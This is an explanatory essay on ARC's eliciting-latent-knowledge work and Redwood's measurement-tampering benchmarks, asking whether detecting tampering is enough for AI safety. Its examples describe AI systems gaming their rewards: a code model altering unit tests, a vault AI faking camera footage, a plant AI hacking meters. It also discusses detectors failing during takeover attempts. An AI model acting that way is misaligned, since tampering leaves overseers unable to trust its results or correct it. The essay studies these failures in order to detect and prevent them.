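# Whether detecting tampering with measurements is enough for AI safety

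## What tampering detection is and how it differs from full elicitation

People who train or direct AI systems often cannot observe the outcome they want, so they judge it from measurements such as camera images, meter readings or software test results. Measurement tampering is interference with how these measurements are produced, so that they show a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) gives the example of a code-writing model that is rewarded when its programs pass unit tests (short checks that a function returns the right result) and sometimes earns the reward by altering the tests instead of doing the task. Tampering detection means taking cases in which every measurement is good and separating those in which the outcome occurred ("real positives" in the paper's terms) from those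 in which tampering produced the good readings ("fake positives").

Tampering detection grew out of a larger problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report honestly the facts it uses to make predictions but does not output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out that problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a vault as their running example.

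### The vault

The vault holds a diamond, and its building is full of sensors and actuators. The right combination of actuator movements can stop even a sophisticated robbery, but these combinations are too complicated for a person to work out, so the owners leave the controls to an AI. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. A search procedure then compares the predicted footage for many action sequences and executes the sequence whose footage looks best. People decide what counts as best. They cannot follow the actions, but they can see in a video whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and the developers train another model on their judgments so that it can score large numbers of predicted videos.

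The search looks for the sequence of actions *a* that maximises E[*h(v)* | *a*], where *v* is the footage that follows and *h(v)* is the score a human viewer would give it. This expression has no term for the diamond, so the diamond's presence affects the expected score only by changing the footage.

When a robber approaches, some action sequences stop him, while others let him take the diamond but leave the camera still showing one. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, a photograph of the diamond is taped over the lens. An accurate predictor forecasts the same reassuring video in both cases, so the viewer scores them equally. But if faking the picture is more reliable than guarding the diamond, the search selects the fake. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best available defence stops the robber 90% of the time, while the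 taped photograph stays in place 99% of the time. If a visible diamond scores 1 and an empty pedestal scores 0, the defence has an expected score of 0.9 and the photograph 0.99.

This involves no malice, and improving the predictor or the search does not help. A more accurate predictor is better at forecasting the effects of subtle tampering, and a wider search is more likely to find it. The problem also arises without planning. If developers instead reward the AI after each simulated robbery that ends with a diamond on screen, training pushes it towards helping the thief fool the camera with his photograph, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

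One could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it, because a sufficiently complex plan might defeat all the cameras together. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### What the predictor knows, and two ways of asking it

In the photograph case, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after the diamond has gone. A forecast based on an untouched camera would wrongly show an empty pedestal. The accuracy of the predictor's forecast therefore depends on latent knowledge, somewhere in its computation, that something is covering the lens.

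Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knowledge" and rely on informal signs. The fact should concern something concrete in the world, with effects that people roughly understand; some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact; and the model's predictions should be good because of that tracking. The taped photograph meets all three conditions. Some cases are borderline, but the proposals they examine already fail on clear ones.

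The obvious approach is to train a second output of the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues call this output the reporter, and it shares the predictor's internal computation. Developers train it on easy situations where people are confident of the right answers, for instance ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. They hope that a reporter that is right about these situations will also be right about those that no person can judge.

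Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in that training. One is an honest reporter, which the report calls a direct translator. It translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor represents the world as a list of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks which human description covers that point, and answers "in the robber's pack". The other is the human simulator, which answers with whatever a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage. In easy situations people are right, so the two reporters agree. When the photograph is over the lens, a viewer is wrong, and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Using such a reporter to vet plans doesn't help the owners, because any plan that fools a viewer also makes the reporter answer that the diamond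 is safe.

The training data cannot determine which of the two will emerge, because both give the same answers on every training example and so have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. But if people are confidently mistaken about even a few examples, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues try to fix this by changing who labels the data. A person operates the vault, devises a trick that other viewers would miss, and labels the result herself, since she knows what she did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a thorough viewer, who checks for every trick that any person could think of, and match her labels each time. It would still miss an attack that corrupted the camera's memory through some undiscovered property of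 transistors. The report describes a series of further proposals and a counterexample to each. Christiano nevertheless put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, meaning however the model works inside, at perhaps 50%.

### Three goals of decreasing ambition

With odds like those it matters how much one asks for. Full elicitation would give people honest answers to any question that the model can answer, including questions that need concepts people do not yet have. Narrow elicitation is confined to questions that people already understand, and to cases in which the answer would be unambiguous to someone who saw what was going on. Tampering detection keeps a single question, whether good-looking measurements are good because the outcome occurred or because of tampering. For the vault, the differences come out like this:

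| Goal | A question it must answer | A question it may leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation | Through what physical effect, perhaps one unknown to science, did the plan corrupt the camera's memory? | Who hired the robber, if the predictor has no information about it? |
| Narrow elicitation | Is the diamond on the pedestal, in the robber's pack or out of the country? | Through what physical effect did the plan corrupt the camera's memory? |
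| Tampering detection | Does the camera show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because of tampering? | Where is the diamond now? |

The immediate target of ARC's 2021 report is narrow elicitation, not full elicitation. Narrow elicitation is also closer to tampering detection than the table suggests. Christiano and colleagues say they most need it to distinguish the expected causal history of an observation from any other history that would have produced the same observation. They do not need an account of what happened in the abnormal cases. If a diamond had been swapped, they would accept the AI saying that the resemblance "just happened by chance", as long as it did not present the case as the ordinary one.

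In November 2022, ARC turned this requirement into a separate research approach. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes testing, when the predictor forecasts a visible diamond on a new input, whether the forecast arises for the normal reason, meaning through the same kind of causes that lay behind that picture in cases without tampering. The test checks only this, so it doesn't need a reporter that can converse about diamonds and robbers. The human simulator, which tells people what they would believe anyway, has no obvious role in it.

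*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that accompanied Redwood's experimental paper, similarly treats tampering detection as a subset of ELK with extra structure. There must be several measurements, or one rich measurement such as a video, and they must be robust enough that they would not all fail together by accident. The outcomes must become apparent soon after the AI acts. Developers must also have a trusted set of examples known to be free of tampering, and an untrusted set that may contain some. Redwood's researchers hope that this structure makes tampering easier to detect than arbitrary latent knowledge is to elicit, though they call that view "quite speculative".

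### Enough for what?

The claim that tampering detection is enough for safety can mean at least three things, and the case for each is different.

"Enough" can mean enough to oversee a particular task. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, by Redwood's researchers, argues most directly for this kind of sufficiency. It claims that "for many tasks" tampering detection would let people oversee, with reasonable accuracy, powerful AI systems that they would otherwise fail to oversee. Its example is an AI that runs a power plant, where the most troublesome failures are things like generating no electricity and hacking the meters to hide it. Instruments that haven't been tampered with register such failures quickly. The claim therefore depends on whether people can measure what matters in a given task at a tolerable cost. The researchers name alignment research as a task where people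 may be unable to do this, since they might recognise good work only once the whole problem is solved.

A second meaning of "enough" is that detection keeps training from systematically teaching a model to tamper. Developers use the detector to withhold reward from tampering. Redwood's researchers can accept some undetected tampering under this standard, provided that the detector learns from its misses and the share of tampering falls towards zero. That is reasonable for low-stakes failures, which do serious harm only when they happen many times, but not for high-stakes failures, where a few actions can cause a catastrophe before the share falls.

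In the most ambitious sense, "enough" means enough to deploy very capable AI. Christiano and colleagues see "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would suffice for this, because people whose AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to grow wiser can put off the hard questions about what they want. That claim is about human safety in general, so success with a power plant's meters would be weak evidence for it. It is also about narrow elicitation, so extending it to tampering detection requires showing that the questions tampering detection leaves out are unnecessary. Even then, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, an AI might learn to earn a perfectly accurate reward throughout training and still seek power once deployed.

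Under any of these meanings, detecting tampering helps only if someone can act on the alarm. In the simplest case, the owners discard the flagged plan and choose another. If the alarm concerns a system already in use, they can shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might have no adequate way to supervise the system on the flagged case.

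Real measurements exist only after the AI has acted, which is too late if its first action does the damage. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* therefore suggests checking the predicted measurements before the AI acts, as the vault's owners would. Safety then depends on the predictor as much as on the detector. If either tends to fail specifically when an AI attempts a takeover, the detector adds little protection.

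## What it means for an observation to have its normal cause

To check footage for tampering, the vault's owners need a standard for what counts as suspicious. Since the picture looks the same with or without tampering, Christiano and colleagues look for that standard in its causal history, the chain of events that ends with the picture in the owners' records. They develop the standard for the case they care about most, in which people have deployed a powerful AI and the cameras show humans who look safe and seem to have the kind of lives they want.

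The history that people have in mind when they see such footage is simple. The AI met everyone's needs and kept them safe, they went on living normal lives, and sensors that still worked as usual recorded them. But other histories could end in the same footage:

- The data do not come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a human.
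- The camera films automata that someone built to look human.
- The camera films real humans, but they are actors with training in how to look happy.
- The original humans are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

The list is ordered from the recording equipment back to the people. An engineer who inspected the camera and its cable would find a fault only in the first two cases. In the other four, the camera accurately records what is in front of it, so tampering has to include staging the scene as well as breaking the instrument.

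### The extra work behind a convincing fake

Christiano and colleagues argue that all these histories break the normal causal structure of the world, and that the footage still looks normal only because someone did additional work. A screen in front of the lens could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if somebody tries hard to make the pictures look right. Similarly, a person whose neurons are under outside control could behave in many more ways than usual, and seems normal only because the controller is impersonating them.

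The argument depends on how specific a normal picture is. ARC points out that an image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, that several cameras show consistent views of it from different angles, and that it hardly changes over time. A real diamond on a pedestal causes all of this at once. Without the diamond, something else has to make the images agree. In an invented example, a screen in front of a camera is equally likely to show any of a million scenes, and only one matches the room, so the screen would match by accident one time in a million. Two independent screens in front of two cameras would both match one time in a trillion.

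The claim that faking takes extra work is stronger for elaborate fakes than for simple faults. A recorder that freezes will keep showing the diamond after a theft, without anyone arranging it. But the freeze still changes the cause of the picture, which now comes from the recorder repeating an old frame. The picture's causal history, rather than the amount of work involved, therefore separates good cases from bad ones. The need for extra work explains why most bad histories would look bad unless someone selected them for looking good. It doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because stopping a robber takes work too.

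### A definition by comparison with known cases

Nobody can list every way an observation could be faked, so ARC's 2022 approach defines the normal case and treats any other cause as suspect. ARC starts from a trusted set of situations in which the camera shows a diamond, and looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts such a specific pattern when run on them. This explanation, written π, is the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on a new input, that forecast has its normal reason if π still explains it.

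The explanation has to be about mechanism. The predictor's training made it match reality, which explains why it forecasts steady diamonds but equally explains why it correctly forecasts a fake. ARC therefore asks instead how the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, turn the input into the picture. A crude predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays put, while a more detailed one might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The normal reason is different in the two models, so developers would have to find it separately for each.

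ARC also gives a general form. Let *f(x)* be a number that depends on what a model does with an input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let *D* be the trusted set of inputs. On *D*, *f* varies around its mean E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, ARC asks how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from new ones. An input can look unusual without involving new mechanisms. For example, strange lighting might make a video of the vault unlike anything in *D*, while the predictor still forecasts a diamond in the ordinary way.

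In a small enough world, one can state the normal cause exactly. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of cells that, in empty space, reappears one square further right and one square further down after four steps. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its own cell is alive. A glider that passes over both therefore sets off the second sensor 100 steps after the first. If a single glider causes every such delay in the trusted cases, then the normal reason for the delay is that one glider passed over both sensors. ARC proposes a similar puzzle in which, in the abnormal case, two separate gliders happen to hit the two sensors with the right timing. The sensor readings can then match those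 of a normal case exactly, even though different events produced them.

The vault is harder because nobody can write down the rules. In 2022, ARC admitted that it had no adequate notion of "explanation". It does not expect to prove that a complex predictor's weights make diamonds persist from one moment to the next, but it hopes to formalise a weaker kind of argument that makes this pattern unsurprising and that further information could overturn.

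In 2021 Christiano and colleagues asked what happened in the world to produce the footage, whereas ARC's 2022 definition concerns what happens inside the predictor. The two accounts agree as long as the predictor tracks the relevant events. If neither the owners nor the predictor detects a thief's swap, the predictor forecasts a diamond for a normal reason, but the footage shows one for an abnormal reason. No test of the predictor's workings could reveal that theft. This is not a failure by the standards of ELK, which aims only to elicit the model's latent knowledge, but it does mean that a normal reason for the forecast doesn't guarantee that the diamond is still in the room.

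Ramana Kumar questions whether the definition makes any progress. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies to its safe-looking forecast. But these conditions conflict, because the predictor's knowing that the diamond is unsafe already rules out the usual explanation. As Kumar sees it, the approach amounts to defining "the predictor knows P" as "there is a mechanistic explanation of the outputs that starts from P", and then declaring ELK solved because one can search for and compare explanations.

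He is right that the definition settles little by itself. A definition that no example can contradict leaves all the risk in the next step, finding the explanations in a real model. But ARC does not claim to have solved ELK. It thinks there is a good chance that nobody will be able to find the explanations, by its own plan or any other. If finding them were the only obstacle left, ARC would consider it progress to have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem.

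### Hard cases

ARC describes a robber who takes the diamond between two frames of video and puts a fake in its place without changing the picture. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. Here it stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made something that reflects light in the same way. Even if every atom in the replacement is in the right position, the picture does not stay the same for the normal reason. A diamond's atoms ordinarily keep their arrangement because the forces between them undo small disturbances, but in this case somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was.

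So swapping the diamond for a perfect replica counts as theft, even though no examination of the stone could reveal the swap. ARC suggests using this to define honesty about the diamond. Under this definition, if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, then whatever the robber did was not stealing. The definition does not settle whether the replica "is" the diamond, or whether the owner is worse off. ARC says it does not care about the semantics, because the cases that matter are those in which humans appear to be safe.

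Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, without the concept of lasting solid objects. Someone asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer yes, because people use "it's the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

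A third possibility is that someone replaces the whole chair within that minute, one tiny piece at a time. Philosophers have long disputed whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, and it is no easier to say whether this is the same chair. Christiano and colleagues leave that question open and insist only that "nothing has happened to it" is still the wrong explanation for why the chair looks the same. The ship looks the same for a different and ordinary reason, which is that people who repair ships choose parts like the old ones. They worked to keep its appearance without deceiving anyone. An abnormal cause is therefore one that differs from the expected cause, and it need not be bad.

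Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Suppose he said 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people never had a better account of why Bob says 7 rather than 4. They treat people's ignorance of the machines the same way as people's ignorance of the chemistry of neurons.

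Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. That explanation corresponds to something in his brain, even if nobody knows how recall works. If someone had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, it would be plainly wrong to explain his answer by saying that he learned it at school.

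The two cases show that a hidden cause counts as abnormal only if it displaces an explanation that people already had. Outside control of neurons was on the list of bad histories, yet Christiano and colleagues do not count it as abnormal when Bob says 7. That rule leaves room for manipulation through choices that people regard as arbitrary. ARC's later test might be stricter, since a predictor that models the machines would predict "7" through a computation it never uses for an ordinary Bob.

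In one example, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and people ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say yes, because something real does produce clusters of illness like this one, and "miasma" is people's word for it. If a poisoner had instead used the guest list to poison all ten, people might still infer miasma, but the AI should say no, because the poisoner only happened to produce the same pattern.

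People can therefore ask about a normal cause even when their theory of it is false, but it is then less clear what counts as that cause. If the guests had fallen ill from spoiled food, it would be hard to say whether miasma was to blame, because the theory was never precise enough to settle such cases. Christiano and colleagues do not ask the AI to explain germs, and they would not accept a dispute about miasma as a compelling counterexample to a proposed solution. They regard such a dispute as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

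An AI is told to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues would ask how the thing on the plate came to be as it is. They think the AI need not correctly answer whether it counts as a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms qualify. If the AI assembled it by methods alien to people, the best available explanation might be that "something beyond your ken happened". An owner who wanted a strawberry from a plant would then know that this isn't one.

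It may also be unclear what counts as a strawberry plant, since the AI might have assembled a plant with the right DNA too. Again one can ask how the plant got its properties, and the ordinary answer is that it grew from the seed of an earlier plant. Repeating the question leads back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything strange, and that plant is undoubtedly a strawberry plant. This is the most useful of the five cases because it offers a way of handling vague concepts. One doesn't have to make a concept more precise if one can trace the history back to a time when it was clear how the concept applied.

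### When people could not interpret the truth

Kumar separates two problems that are easy to confuse in the story of the vault. The first is that observations may mislead people about a situation they would judge correctly if they could see it. Anyone who walked into the vault and found a photograph taped over the lens and an empty pedestal would know that the diamond was gone. Better cameras address only this problem. The second is that the world may be in a state that people cannot interpret even when they see it directly. Someone with a complete list of the atoms on the plate might still not know whether to call them a strawberry.

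Narrow elicitation, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe it, sets aside ambiguous questions and targets misleading observations. They accept that important events may take place that people cannot understand or even ask about. They argue that safety doesn't require an answer in such cases, because in a world that is going well, people are clearly safe. In their view, if it becomes unclear whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

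They also distinguish between not understanding a cause and not understanding an outcome. If every human is dead but cameras show happy humans for reasons nobody understands, the AI's answers must distinguish this from a case in which the humans are actually safe for reasons nobody understands. People can understand the outcome in both cases, even though they can't understand what caused it.

This answer depends on the predictor and the humans sharing some concepts. *Core assumptions of ELK* points out that work on ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily complex and alien, yet assumes that it "knows" about the diamond and finds this knowledge useful. The post concludes that the diamond must be a natural abstraction, a concept that is useful to both humans and the predictor however much they otherwise differ. That seems a safe assumption for a diamond, since anything that predicts camera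 images of the pedestal has to track whatever is reflecting the light. It is less obvious for concepts like "healthy" or "happy".

### Whether human concepts hold up under optimisation

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, doubts that the concepts are adequate for this purpose. He reads ARC as assuming that, in every case that matters, there is a judgment people would make if they knew all the facts. He thinks no such state of knowledge exists, because there are several ways to inform a person, and they can lead to different judgments even in mildly interesting cases.

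Averaging over the different ways of informing people would not make the assumption hold. An average does no harm when people converge on a few sensible answers. But sometimes people have views about how they want to process the information, and would reject a simple average as biased. When they do not converge, Steiner would want the AI to notice that the question is beyond their ability to judge and to give their opinion little weight.

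Christiano replied that he asks for less than this. The AI only has to avoid unambiguously bad answers, and its answer is probably acceptable if there is some way of revealing the facts after which a person could defensibly agree with it. He also pointed out that ELK doesn't involve asking how good an outcome is. It can be ambiguous whether a diamond stayed in a room, but he considers that a fairly different situation. He asked for a concrete case where people might judge differently and where it would be catastrophic for the AI to miss the correct judgment.

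Steiner thinks this amounts to asking for cases in which people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that such cases exist. Reaching one by accident might be tolerable, but optimisation may push an AI's plans towards the limits of human judgment, where such cases are common.

Steiner's objection is much weaker against an AI that must say whether things came about in the usual way than against one that must classify the things it has made. A chair that nobody has touched is plainly different from one that somebody has secretly swapped, even if "the same chair" is hopelessly vague. Similarly, an AI might build objects so strange that it becomes unclear what counts as a strawberry, but whether a given one grew on a plant that people had before would still be a clear question.

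The remaining objection is that "normal" is also a human concept with unclear boundaries. The list of bad histories includes actors trained to look happy, but it does not clearly include people whom an AI has encouraged since childhood to be cheerful, and many cases lie between the two. Without optimisation, few real histories would fall near the boundary. But if a search keeps whatever plan passes the test, and plans near the boundary are easier to carry out than actually making people's lives go well, the search will tend to end up there.

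Christiano and colleagues prefer to leave borderline cases until the clear ones are solved. That is a sensible order for research, but it offers no assurance about a deployed system that searches for plans.

Two of the replies also conflict in borderline cases. In his exchange with Steiner, Christiano accepts any answer a well-informed person could defend. In the report, he and his colleagues treat doubt about whether people are safe as a sign that something has already gone wrong. An AI that meets the first standard could report that everyone is fine in situations that should cause alarm by the second. The owners would have to reject any plan that leads to a situation where both "safe" and "not safe" are defensible answers, so they would need to know which situations those are.

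The strawberry method helps if the history contains an earlier step that was clearly abnormal, such as an AI replacing the people or starting to control their neurons. It helps much less with a gradual change in which each year closely resembles the one before, because there may be no identifiable step at which the normal cause stopped operating.

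## The argument that ruling out tampering could keep people safe

Suppose the vault's owners had a test that caught every abnormal cause, including the gradual ones. They would know that the footage was accurate, but they would still need a way to use it to stay safe. ARC and Redwood Research have each described how people might do that, and their claims differ in strength.

Christiano and colleagues claim that people could probably deploy powerful AI safely if they had narrow elicitation, which provides more than a tampering detector does. Roger and colleagues at Redwood assume only the detector and make a smaller claim, that it would be enough for overseeing many tasks. Neither group offers a proof. Christiano and colleagues call their procedure an illustration of why narrow elicitation may be enough, and say it is not meant to be precise or even necessarily desirable.

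### ARC's premises

Christiano and colleagues argue in prose, but their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. When the world is going well, it is easy to recognise that people are safe.
2. Doubt about whether people are alive, healthy or happy is itself a warning, so the AI does not have to get the unclear cases right.
3. People can leave harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves.
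4. In the meantime, an AI can protect them and keep their options open.

If all four are true, an AI can serve people well without understanding what is ultimately good for them, much as a vault can protect a diamond no matter what the owner plans to do with it.

The premise about unclear cases is more convincing for "alive" than for "happy". If nobody can tell whether a city's inhabitants are alive, something has surely gone wrong. But in any large population some people are grieving, some are in a coma, and some have taken up a way of life their neighbours don't understand. An alarm that went off whenever someone's happiness was in doubt would never stop. The owners could make it usable by restricting it to whether people are alive, fed and free to move about, but it would then miss much of what can go wrong in a life.

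Deferring hard questions works only if they can wait. One of ARC's examples is whether an alien form of life has moral value, which may depend on concepts that people do not yet have. If an AI gathering resources for humanity came across such life, it would have to decide how to treat it before people had answered that question. Leaving the life alone might mean giving up the resources.

### Judging one day at a time

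An AI that plans needs an objective. Asking it how good an action's consequences would be goes far beyond narrow elicitation, so Christiano and colleagues replace this natural question with a long series of small ones, each covering about 24 hours.

Imagine that the AI is deciding whether to lock its owner's front door tonight. It can predict one version of her who wakes up tomorrow behind a locked door, and another who wakes up behind an unlocked one. She asks plain questions about both. If one version had dinner and the other missed a meal, she will probably prefer the one who ate, and would rather leave her next decision to that version of herself. She makes no attempt to work out what the lock will do to the next century. In a simple world without chance, the procedure runs as follows:

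1. Today's owner looks across all the futures the AI is considering and picks the person she would most like to delegate to. Call this person H₁.
2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick after asking it the same kinds of questions. This is H₂.
3. It predicts H₂'s choice, H₃, and continues in this way for a long time, until it reaches a final delegate, H_limit.
4. It takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like most.

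Only today's owner actually answers any questions. The rest of the chain consists of predictions that the AI makes before it touches the lock.

Her default choice is a version of herself from the near future, because she trusts people who are similar to her. She can also pick someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, or even a machine. She does not have to think of every question herself. Two AI systems could debate which candidate she should choose, each supporting its predictions with honest answers from the predictor. The chooser could also be a family or a firm instead of one person.

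Today's owner can judge only what happens nearby, but a delegate far along the chain has had time to learn and may understand what matters in the long run. The owner can therefore aim at things she does not yet understand by deferring to that delegate.

This seems to require an AI that can forecast the opinions of people many generations away. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to do so in detail. They think much cruder reasoning is enough, such as that future humans will be unhappy if they have no power. The AI could then keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and let them decide later how to use it. An AI with bad aims would face a similar problem, because it would have to gather resources for future copies of itself, which would do the same for their own copies. ARC hopes that an equally capable aligned AI could reason the same way, with only the extra work of understanding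 what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

The four steps simplify the real world. Because outcomes are uncertain, each person has to choose among probability distributions over successors, and it isn't obvious how to combine the views of all the people who might result. A successor may also find no food tonight and wish the AI had acted differently yesterday. The AI should learn from that complaint before it acts, which complicates the scheme considerably. The procedure also relies on conditional questions, such as what the owner would say next week if the AI took an action it may never take. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask the AI such questions. They think it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

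They state four further assumptions that are critical to the proposal:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and preserve options.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Until then the systems provide the basics, as current moral views define them, and doing so does not stop them acquiring resources.
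- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable, and can also follow reasoning of that complexity.

None of these assumptions is about tampering, so a perfect tampering detector would not make any of them true. Some of them could be false even if every camera were accurate.

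### Whether the chain drifts

If each person makes a small mistake in choosing a successor, the mistakes may add up. Let *p* be the chance that a day's choice introduces an error that nobody later in the chain can or will reverse. If the days are independent, the chance of no such error in *n* days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the daily risk *p* were 0.1%, an invented figure, the chance of getting through a year without an irreversible error would be 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. The chance of getting through ten years would be below 3%. A 90% chance of getting through a century would require a daily risk of about one in 350,000.

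That calculation assumes that people never get better at choosing, whereas ARC hopes for "smarter and smarter delegates". If the daily risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the chance of never making an irreversible error levels off at about 48%, however long the chain continues. The improvement helps a great deal, but most of the risk comes early, when the people choosing are still much like those alive now.

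It matters even more whether people can undo their mistakes. If errors still occur on 0.1% of days, but someone has a 5% chance of noticing and correcting the error on each later day, the chain will be off course only about 2% of the time in the long run. The worst errors are therefore those that damage the ability to notice errors. Someone who picks a successor with a poor diet can reverse the choice next week, but a successor who has joined a group that teaches its members never to doubt it will probably choose another believer.

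Christiano and colleagues say it is not at all clear that the process leads somewhere good, but that the question is basically the same without AI. People already make choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that their future selves will choose well in turn. The authors compare both cases to a "bucket brigade", a line of people who pass buckets of water from hand to hand. They argue that with an AI's help, people could still change as slowly and cautiously as they do now.

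The reply is fair but limited. Every alternative that leaves people in charge also trusts them to govern their own development, so it would be odd to reject a method of directing AI for doing so. However, "no worse than life without AI" is a weaker conclusion than "safe", and it holds only if the AI doesn't make people more likely to choose bad successors.

It might, because in ordinary life nobody searches through thousands of possible tomorrows for the one that today's self will like best. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of a person's 10,000 possible successors looks better than all the others because of a hidden flaw. If her successor were drawn at random each day, she would become the flawed one about once in 27 years. An AI that examined all 10,000 and offered her the one she liked best would offer the flawed one every day.

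Christiano and colleagues call this danger "adverse selection" in a footnote. They suggest that if the person who looks best is unusually likely to choose badly, one might prefer to delegate to a distribution over people. In the invented example, choosing at random among the 100 most attractive candidates would cut the daily chance of getting the flawed one from 100% to 1%. That is a large improvement, but the risk would still be a hundred times higher than in ordinary life. The remedy also depends on the flaw being rare among attractive candidates, and it may not be rare if someone else is working to produce it.

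Drift would affect what the AI does today less than where people eventually end up. Delegates who disagree about almost everything may still agree that it was good for their ancestors not to die in a robot uprising. If the AI acts only on such points of agreement, it can keep people safe now even though the later links in the chain are unreliable. But it can't rely on such agreement to choose between plans that all keep people alive but lead them to value different things.

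### Keeping options open among rivals

Cautious people can put off decisions only if others don't settle them first. Christiano and colleagues consider the main priority to be keeping people who take the conservative approach competitive, so that less patient actors don't make them irrelevant. Two of their assumptions, that safety is easy to provide and that people can gain influence while they wait, go back to Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The essay supposes that, whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could adopt an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning power they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

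Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, points out that strategy-stealing could give people flexible influence without getting them most of what they want, for instance if some opportunities exist only for those who act early. He also doubts that people would compete on equal terms, because they may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano thinks this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

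Dai's deeper objection is that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to her mistakes, including any failure to see what a subtle rival is doing. It will then do worse than an AI that understood her real goals and planned for them directly. So the more closely the AI sticks to what she would approve, the less able it is to match the unaligned AI's strategies.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he means a preference for the AI to make money and leave the user in control of it or, better still, to acquire influence that she can use to get what she wants. He doesn't mean a preference such as an instruction to start a car company because such companies are said to be profitable. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier examples, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was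 using the phrase for narrow wishes when discussing safety and for much broader ones when discussing competitiveness. Christiano answered that he had meant the preferences a person would have on reflection, and that the narrow examples described components used in training, not the AI that people would finally deploy.

The clarification removes the contradiction but makes the proposal more demanding. Christiano observes that a user can't tell whether she is in control of the situation, so her preference for being in control has to be one she would hold on reflection. She can't find out from cameras that accurately record her daily life either. Her house, her bank balance and her breakfast can all look right, for the normal reasons, while someone else gains control of decisions that will matter in twenty years. The fourth premise, that an AI can keep people's options open, therefore requires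 the AI to recognise which resources and positions will matter later, and to report honestly on whether people still hold them.

### Redwood's more modest claim

Roger and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by asking for less. Their scheme is for tasks whose results show up quickly, usually within a week, and it has three parts:

1. A human overseer sees everything that goes into the AI and everything that comes out.
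2. The developers give the overseer robust and redundant measurements of all the consequences that could help in judging whether the AI acted well.
3. Using the detector, they train the AI not to tamper with these measurements.

The measurements have to be reliable when nobody tampers with them, but they need not withstand an AI that tries to fool them. Training removes the tampering, and the overseer can then trust the measurements. The developers might discard a fixed percentage of cases, starting with the most suspicious-looking. If this throws out some honest successes, the AI loses a little deserved reward and learns to produce results that are good and also look good. That is a smaller problem than rewarding tampering, which teaches the AI to tamper.

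In the power-plant example, the AI might hide that it is generating no electricity either by hacking the meters or by buying electricity elsewhere and reselling it.

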